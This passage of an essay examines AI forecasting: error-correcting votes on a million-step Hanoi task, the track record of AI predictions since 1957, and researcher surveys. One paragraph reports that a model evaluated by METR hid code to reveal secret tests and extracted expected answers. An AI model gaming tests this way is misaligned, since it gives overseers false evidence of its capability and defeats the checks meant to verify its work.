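*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) also applies von Neumann's method directly to language models. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

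Meyerson and colleagues split the job into single moves. In each call, they gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. They used the new position in the next call, so the model never had to work from a long and possibly confusing history.

For every move the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree with each other, the correct move wins a race to be k votes ahead with probability

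pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what the researchers saw for short answers, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. The chance of solving the whole puzzle is then about 99.9%. It would be about 4% with a simple majority of three, and less than 1 in 10^450 with no voting.

The system also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, and asked again. Such answers tended to come from confused reasoning, and repairing their format would have let them count in the vote.

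The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that does no extended reasoning. Most moves needed only the first few votes, though one took 18 rounds. The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so in theory the method extends to far longer jobs at a modest extra cost per step.

This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be done about compounding errors in an autoregressive model, but a weaker answer to doubts about long tasks in general. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Each step had one correct move, which anyone could find from the current position alone. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test reliability.

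METR counts solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The Hanoi moves have to happen in order, but they are otherwise like those problems, because no move is harder than the rest or depends on remembering earlier attempts. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Meyerson and colleagues list as an open question whether there are important problems that nobody can break into small enough steps.

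### Shared mistakes and missing checks

The hardware analogy predicts well when errors are independent and something can detect them. GPT-4.1-mini's errors on the Hanoi puzzle were close to independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 positions, it never got the same position wrong twice. In the full run, however, when the researchers counted overlong answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain.

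Voting helps much less if even a small share of errors is common to all the parts. In the earlier three-way vote, where each part is right 99% of the time, suppose a tenth of each part's errors are shared by all three. The chance of completing 100 steps then falls from 97% to 88%, and adding more voters cannot raise it above about 90%. Two tubes rarely burn out at the same moment, but three copies of one program contain the same bug, so they all give the same wrong answer and it wins the vote.

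Writing several versions of a program separately protects against errors less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The researchers ran the versions on a million test cases and found that they failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Copies of a language model have even more in common than those students did. On the tasks that GPT-5 failed in every run, taking a vote among the runs would not have helped.

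An outside check can catch a mistake that all the copies share. Software developers can check a program by running tests, but a capable agent may find a way to pass them without doing the work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid code in its submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

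Tubes did not look for ways to pass inspection, so experience with them gives no warning of this.

Much professional work can't be checked quickly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Different definitions of a task may explain some of the gap, but the gap also fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messy work.

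*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with new tasks, including some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Voting among the designs would not have helped, because a vote among poor designs still selects a poor one, and it could take months of use to find out whether a promising one was any good. For work like this, the old worry that errors compound over long jobs still reasonably describes current systems. It is a poor basis for predicting the next ones, because a model with better judgement would need fewer corrections.

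## Dated predictions by individuals, 1957 to today

A forecast with a date is much easier to score than a general lesson such as "errors compound". The most famous dated forecasts come from the founders of AI research. People often quote them in a single line to show that AI experts are too optimistic. Some look less foolish in context, and one may be fabricated.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon's chess forecast was one of four in a 1957 talk he wrote with Allen Newell. Within ten years, he said, a computer would be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs" or, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote it in full, "of qualitative statements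 about the characteristics of computer programs".

The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show the evidence Simon relied on. He and his colleagues had a program that found proofs in logic. Another program could learn to tell an O from an A, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon warned his audience that such programs were "still very few". He extrapolated from how quickly the first ones had appeared, so his mistake came from early success rather than long experience with an older technology.

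Simon's chess forecast took forty years to come true. His theorem forecast took about as long, if one counts the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s that a program settled in 1996. The music forecast is hard to score because Simon didn't say which critics he meant. Most psychological theories never became programs. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read the articles about Simon's chess program and laughed at the forecast, "because I knew too much about chess". The person was recalling this long afterwards, but knowing chess does seem to have been a better guide to the next ten years than knowing the program.

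Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of many early forecasts and concluded that people exaggerate some of them. His main example is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

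This reading is generous, because comparative advantage is about which work is most economical to give to people, and people can have a comparative advantage even if machines can do everything. Simon made separate claims about technology and economics, and the one about technology was wrong. His list of the work people would keep has held up much better, and it resembles the bottlenecks to automation that Frey and Osborne described in 2013.

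I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, changed his forecast several times in print. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years, if one was built within a century. He expected that it could then design a better machine, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would exist before 2000. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years.

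Between 1962 and 1970, Good pushed his predicted date back by sixteen years, and even the latest date he gave, 2004, was too early. But he gave ranges, and once a rough probability, which few other forecasters of the time did.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 at the time and died in 2016 without seeing it happen. The word "may" makes the statement hard to call false. In 1967 he wrote more definitely that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Thirty years later a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no program could follow an ordinary conversation.

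### "From three to eight years"

In November 1970, the reporter Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as saying that in "from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal.

Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach described seeing the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on it, said the team was changing computers at the time and never gave Darrach a demonstration. The article misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who expected an intelligent machine in four to four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this view before 1981.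 The quotation shouldn't count against Minsky, but his forecast from 1967 is genuine.

Darrach also wrote that many computer scientists dismissed talk of machine autonomy, and that most of these sceptics were "engineers who work mainly with technical problems in computer hardware". If he was right, people with hardware experience tended to be more pessimistic, and the pessimists' predictions were more accurate over the next twenty years. This would be one of the few direct observations linking computing experience to forecast accuracy, but the article is unreliable, so it is weak evidence.

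### The sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. He argued that people cope with the world through a largely unconscious background sense of what matters in a situation, which no set of formal rules could capture. He concluded that early successes on simple problems were no evidence that the same methods would lead to intelligence. AI researchers mostly ridiculed him.

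Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers, but after reading the report he judged that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. The history of Cyc and expert systems supports that judgement.

Dreyfus's predictions hold up less well for later machines. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", though Muehlhauser thinks he meant one programmed with explicit rules. Taken literally, the claim was wrong, since language models run on digital computers and handle a great deal of context that nobody wrote down. He was right if he meant only rule-based programs, but then his report gives no reason to doubt programs that learn. In the report he made fun of chess programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old, and within a few years the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself. In 2007, five years before neural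 networks became the dominant approach to image recognition, he said of AI researchers, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up."

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed AI for a British research council in 1973. His main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies as a problem grows. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead five moves by each side means searching roughly 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly three thousand trillion. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore fail on a real one.

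Lighthill was right about the programs of his day, and the British government later ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. Later programs got around the problem he described by searching faster and learning which possibilities to ignore, as AlphaGo did. He also thought the general-purpose robot was a mirage. That view has held up well, since home robots still need help with unfamiliar chores more than fifty years later.

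Dreyfus and Lighthill were outsiders, but some people with long experience of computing were sceptical too. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy objected that Pierce's description was "based on computers as they are today." When Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the time could learn to read print faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Pierce was right to doubt that much would happen soon, and McCarthy's objection, though also correct, took several decades to matter.

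Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the best predictions. He said at the same panel that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a new kind of machine, in which groups of components work together and no single part has a simple function. This is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he wrote that research on such networks had a long-range future, but he didn't expect spectacular results within a decade or two. He also warned that forecasts of technology are usually too conservative, because people predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes.

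Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied AI in the 1960s for less than 15 hours, he might have believed Simon and Minsky, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't know, because he has already seen how things turned out.

### Should past hype lower today's forecasts?

Muehlhauser reviewed the history of AI predictions partly to test the common argument that, because AI experts have been too optimistic before, we should discount their current predictions. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as something that might happen within a few decades. Many had learned from the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems, and senior researchers warned against overselling even those.

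The collection of forecasts Muehlhauser examined has only three forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, which is one sign of the change, though people may have held opinions without publishing them. The earlier optimism was never universal. The collection has only five forecasts made by AI scientists before 1971, and in a 1972 poll the largest group of computer scientists expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years.

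If researchers have already corrected their forecasts for past hype, a reader who discounts those forecasts again corrects for the same error twice. Suppose a researcher's first guess is that human-level AI is 20 years away. The researcher remembers that such guesses used to be three times too short, and so publishes a forecast of 60 years. A reader who triples that forecast will expect human-level AI in 180 years.

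The correction may even have gone too far, possibly in Roger Schank's forecast of fifty years and Robin Hanson's of a century. Such long forecasts are hard to score before human-level AI arrives, but progress in Go and language came much sooner than it would have at a steady pace.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews describes making this mistake as a journalist. In 2015 he went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and found many people worried about advanced AI. He wrote an article arguing that their concern distracted from global poverty. He assumed that computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing if the danger were real, and he distrusted any argument that required imagining technology that didn't exist. Eleven years later he calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

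Matthews now trusts the people he met much more, and argues that several of them or their associates have also made accurate short-term forecasts. However, he works for a funder from the same movement, and he picked his examples after seeing who had succeeded. He also mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists from the 1990s whose similar speculation went badly wrong. His own mistake still shows that a person can be too sceptical about AI without ever having been disappointed by it, because he had no experience with expert systems.

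The argument for discounting a forecast is stronger when the forecaster relies on a burst of recent successes, as Simon did in 1957. It is weaker when the forecaster already allows for past hype or bases the date on a measured trend.

### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, rather than relying on famous examples. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected the predictions from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some sort of date for human-level AI.

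Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. This made the predictions comparable but lost much of the information in them. McCarthy once said "five to 500 years", which would become 252 years under this rule. Very few people stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the collection or measure its calibration.

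Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about AI predictions. The theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying did poorly. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 put AI within five years of the expected death. The theory that people always predict AI is about twenty years away did better, with 34 of 95 predictions falling 16 to 25 years ahead. Predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

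Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, was a mistake. It had suggested that expertise was worthless for predicting AI. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how the person arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. A researcher who gave an argument or a model could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert.

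Exactly 62 predictions had the label "expert authority", the same as the number of experts in the paper. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was on the expert side. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong supplied new figures that sorted people by their work:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
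|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different. The people outside AI and futurism were the most pessimistic, so at least in this collection, people working in AI were not unusually pessimistic. The AGI researchers were the most optimistic, possibly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. The groups are also tiny. The percentages fit groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13% in the fourth row would be a single prediction. These figures don't show which group was right, because nearly all the predicted dates were still in the future.

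The way people collect predictions can also make the sample unrepresentative. Muehlhauser sorted a cleaned-up version of the database with 65 predictions and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews from 2011 and 2012. Those futurists had ties to the institute that built the database, and most of the interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Most early papers on AI gave no date for human-level AI. Researchers who thought it was far off had little reason to say so, and editors looking for striking quotations would have been unlikely to quote them if they did.

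### Computer trends and a feel for the field

The three predictions from the quiet years between 1971 and 1992 all used the same method. Hans Moravec made two of them and David Waltz made the third. They estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer power until the two met. If the brain is B times as powerful as an affordable computer, and computers double in power every d years, the wait is

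d × log₂(B).

The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated power, so large errors in that estimate change the date relatively little. If the estimate is a thousand times too low, computers need only about ten more doublings, which adds 15 to 20 years at a doubling time of 18 months to two years.

But the method assumes that intelligence arrives once the hardware is fast enough. Armstrong and Sotala call this type of argument "Moore's law hence AI", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They say people can predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work, but mostly can't when it needs a new insight. They give the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem from 1859, as an example of the second kind, since mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

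In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers had passed it by 2002 and graphics cards for home computers by about 2017, but human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware. Researchers still had to invent the transformer and learn how to train very large models.

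Even so, forecasts that extrapolated computing trends look better now than most that relied on intuition about the field. Kurzweil, who also extrapolated these trends, has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, though Kurzweil's public bet requires two-hour interviews. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five well-known cases, including Dreyfus and Kurzweil, and concluded that models do better than expert judgement. Five hand-picked cases can't establish that, but the conclusion agrees with the research Kahneman and Klein cite comparing formulas with professional judgement.

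One possible reason is that researchers' intuitions depend on how their field has been doing lately. Simon and Minsky had just seen the first programs work, and the dates they predicted were decades too early. The specialists Hanson questioned had mostly seen slow progress in their own subfields, and extrapolating that pace gave dates centuries away. Trends in computing power, by contrast, continue through both AI booms and AI winters.

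### Brooks marks his own predictions

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He is one of the few forecasters who cite long experience as their reason, saying that his predictions drew on 42 years of watching AI and robotics professionally.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his predictions had done pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall, which may surprise people who thought him a pessimist in 2018. For instance, he had thought that a laboratory robot might be able to carry a parcel from a van to inside a customer's front door as early as 2025, but none could. He compared his record with twenty predictions about self-driving that car and technology executives had made by 2017. None of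 the eighteen whose dates had passed had come true.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks scored seven more predictions in mid-2026, before their dates had arrived, which left 19 open. Many of his predictions say that an event will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is correct even if the event happens fifty years later or never. It is wrong only if the event happens earlier, which would show that the forecaster was too pessimistic. For example, Brooks said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, so he counts the prediction as accurate, even though he thinks the date was probably "wildly optimistic". Someone who had written "not before 2100" beside every item would also have been right about most of them.

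At least one development arguably came earlier than Brooks predicted. He had said that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they liked in a major US city, even within a limited area, before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", "8 years earlier than I predicted". He doesn't count this as a mistake, because remote staff sometimes help the cars, and he invented a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases. He has a point, since companies in 2018 were promising cars that needed no such help. But his date would have badly misled anyone who used it to plan a taxi business.

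He graded some of his other predictions more strictly. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he now counts services with remote helpers, which makes the prediction easier to disprove. He will probably be right, as Waymo had only 13 operating areas in November 2026. He also gave himself a poor mark for predicting a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025, though by then some chatbots could save notes from earlier conversations.

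Brooks predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would build on work that someone had already published. Language models fit this prediction well, but he says he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the big thing would be. His 2018 list has no dates for writing, programming or mathematics, where AI later advanced fastest. His predictions about home robots have been the most reliable. A company he co-founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots, so he has had plenty of feedback on how robots handle clutter and stairs.

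Moravec had a background similar to Brooks's. They overlapped at Stanford in the late 1970s, when Moravec's robot cart needed about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. Moravec took this as a sign that robots needed much faster computers, which were on their way, while Brooks became one of the best-known critics of AI hype. People with similar experience of slow machines can evidently make different forecasts.

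### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton had helped develop neural networks since the 1980s, and his students built the one that won the image-recognition contest in 2012. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10%, and that they are in severely short supply. In 2025 Hinton said he had meant only image analysis. This changes how his prediction should be judged, because his forecast about capability was much better than his career advice.

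Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reports on DAMO RADAR, a system that Alibaba and several partners described in *Science* in September 2026. It reads abdominal CT scans and can look for 146 conditions in 18 organs. Its average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of the 26 radiologists the researchers compared it with. This result came just within Hinton's ten-year limit, though it covers only one study and one difficult kind of scan. His five-year date was too early for general reading of this kind, since earlier systems mostly looked for one disease at a time.

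Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Radiologists using DAMO RADAR found more disease and spent over 30% less time, which could let a hospital employ fewer of them or examine more patients. So far, demand for scans has kept hospitals hiring. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area has a shortage of about 600 technologists, who take the images.

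People had judged what expert systems could do by whether offices kept using them. Hinton made the reverse mistake when he concluded that radiologists' jobs would disappear because a program would be able to read scans. His experience with neural networks helped him predict what the program could do, but it taught him little about how hospitals are paid. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

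## Surveys of AI researchers and whether seniority matters

Brooks and Hinton chose to make their predictions in public. A survey also collects answers from researchers who would never have volunteered a date.

Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, published the results of an early one. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field said when they expected a machine as intelligent as a human adult. 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. (Rounding takes the total to 101%.)

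Nearly three quarters of those polled thought human-level AI would take more than 20 years, although *Life* had reported only two years earlier that Minsky expected it in three to eight years. Early researchers were not uniformly optimistic, at least by 1972, but the poll doesn't show what they thought in 1957.

As a group, the respondents were still too optimistic. The most optimistic 27% had been proved wrong by 1992, and the next 32% by 2022. If the forecasts of that 32% were spread evenly between those years, the median forecast was about 2014. The most pessimistic group, which was also the largest, has not been proved wrong.

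### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts has run the best-known modern series of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. For the first two rounds, it contacted people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added four more venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, from 17% and 15% of the people contacted. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about the dangers of AI would not be especially likely to take part.

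Some respondents predicted when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others predicted when "full automation of labor" would be reached, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions included an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the answers are meant to be forecasts of capability.

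Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against years. Half received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the number of years for each. The other half received numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40, and estimated the probability for each. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year when that average reaches 50%.

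An average probability of 50% can mean that respondents are unsure, or that half are certain of one answer and half of the other. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found something close to the second pattern in the 2023 answers about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another near 100%. Answers about tasks were less polarised.

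Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about their methods that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

### How far the dates moved

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

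The date by which surveyed researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out in that time. It then moved by 13 years in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT. The venues added to the survey don't seem to explain the jump, because people who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. This fits the suspicion that researchers' intuitions follow recent news from their field.

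But forecasts for narrower tasks changed less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 such tasks in both 2022 and 2023. The predicted dates moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later.

Whether the question asks about "tasks" or "occupations" makes a much bigger difference than any of these shifts. In 2023, the forecast for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks. This is strange, since occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, suggest several explanations. People answered the occupation question after thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. They may have had physical work in mind, or been thinking about adoption despite instructions not to.

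Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. Those who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. When Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and used the median respondent's probability instead of the average, the 50% date was 2073.

The 2023 answers also contradict each other. The combined forecast for machines that can do every task was 2047, but the forecast for solving one famous open problem in mathematics was 2050, even though solving it is one of those tasks. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views.

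These effects limit what surveys can reveal about experience. If veterans answered one poll and newcomers another, their forecasts could differ by several decades because of the wording alone.

### Milestones that can now be checked

The narrower tasks are easier to score. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The 2016 dates below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the first survey.

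| Result | Task | Year with a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Write simple Python programs from a specification | About 2024 (2016 survey) | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Earlier | Write a good high-school history essay | About 2026 (2016 survey) | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Earlier | Match the best students in the Putnam maths contest | About 2050 (2016 survey) | In 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best student had scored 90 |
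| Earlier | Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | By 2033 (2023 survey) | Google DeepMind's CodeMender was supplying fixes to open-source projects by 2025, with human review |
| Earlier | Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023 survey) | AI seems to have done this in September 2026 |
| About right | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 (2016 survey) | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
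| About right | Translate as well as a fluent amateur | About 2024 (2016 survey) | Language models were roughly this good in major languages by 2024 |
| Later | Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | About 2022 (2016 survey) | AlphaStar beat most ranked players in 2019, but it received data directly from the game |
| Later | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 (2016 survey) | Robots could fold clothes in 2024, but slowly |
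| Later | Assemble any LEGO set with a general-purpose robot | About 2024 (2016 survey) | No robot had shown this by the end of 2024 |

Counting all the rows would make the respondents look more pessimistic than they were, because by 2026 a forecast of 2050 can only have been wrong if the event came early. The seven tasks with forecast dates up to 2026 are a fairer group. Two came early, two came roughly on time and three were late.

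If the 50% dates were well calibrated, AI would achieve about half the tasks before their dates and half after. Two were early and three were late, which is consistent with good calibration, but seven tasks are too few to measure it.

StarCraft is hard to score because laboratories largely moved on to other problems after 2019. A well-funded team might have managed the task within a year, which would make it feasible by AI Impacts' definition even though no one demonstrated it. Laundry is a clearer miss, since several companies were trying hard to sell robots that could do household chores.

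Both robot tasks came later than forecast, while writing and programming came earlier. The respondents had expected a robot to fold laundry four years before a program could write a good school essay. Moravec had described the pattern behind this mistake, known as Moravec's paradox, 28 years earlier. Evidently, people who know a general lesson from older AI research don't always apply it.

### Mathematics

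The largest known error in the series concerns mathematics. In 2023, respondents forecast when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human input. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of 27 years. Respondents expected it to be 22 years before AI could routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals.

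Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) describes the next round of the survey. In December 2024, the median estimate from more than 1,000 researchers for solving such a problem was about 2054. That was about four years later than in the previous round, even though a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024.

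Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, though formal validation could take several years. The problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Armstrong and Sotala's example of an unpredictable advance, followed in November, also with AI.

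To see how bad the forecast was, suppose that someone thinks the problem has the same chance of falling each year and puts the 50% point 29 years away. The chance that it falls within the first 21 months is

1 − 0.5^(1.75/29) ≈ 4%.

A 4% forecast of something that happened gets a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. The researchers' actual curves may have given the early years more or less weight than this, and some individuals will have done much better than the median.

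Other forecasters also failed to predict it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

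Todd says he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Many researchers may have thought the same. They may also have assumed that research mathematics would be hard for machines because few people can do it. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category of answer was "Computer and Mathematical".

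But a computer can check a formal proof automatically, so a machine learning system can attempt a huge number of problems and learn from which attempts succeed. No comparable test exists for whether a novel is good.

Experience with expert systems probably isn't the main cause of this error. In 2023 half of the respondents had spent five years or less in their main area of AI, and all of them had recently published at AI venues where machine learning dominated. Most had no memory of the 1980s, so researchers can evidently be far too pessimistic without experience of that era. This doesn't show whether veterans would have done better or worse.

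### Do senior researchers give different answers?

If disappointment with older technology makes people cautious, researchers who have been in the field longest should predict later dates. Three sets of comparisons address this, and none shows a clear effect of seniority on the predicted dates.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used a 2016 survey of AI researchers to test whether a respondent's seniority or number of citations predicted when they expected high-level machine intelligence, and found that neither did. Where respondents had studied as undergraduates mattered much more. Those with degrees from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America in 74.

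Grace and colleagues divided respondents to the 2023 survey into four groups by time in the field, and again by number of citations. Neither had a significant effect on the forecasts. But each group had only 36 to 65 people, and their answers varied widely. Adamczewski found that, among respondents who supplied years, the middle 70% put the 50% date between 7 and 50 years away.

A rough calculation shows what such groups could miss. If answers with that spread follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is about 0.95. The newest and most experienced groups had 65 and 59 members, so the standard error of the difference between them is

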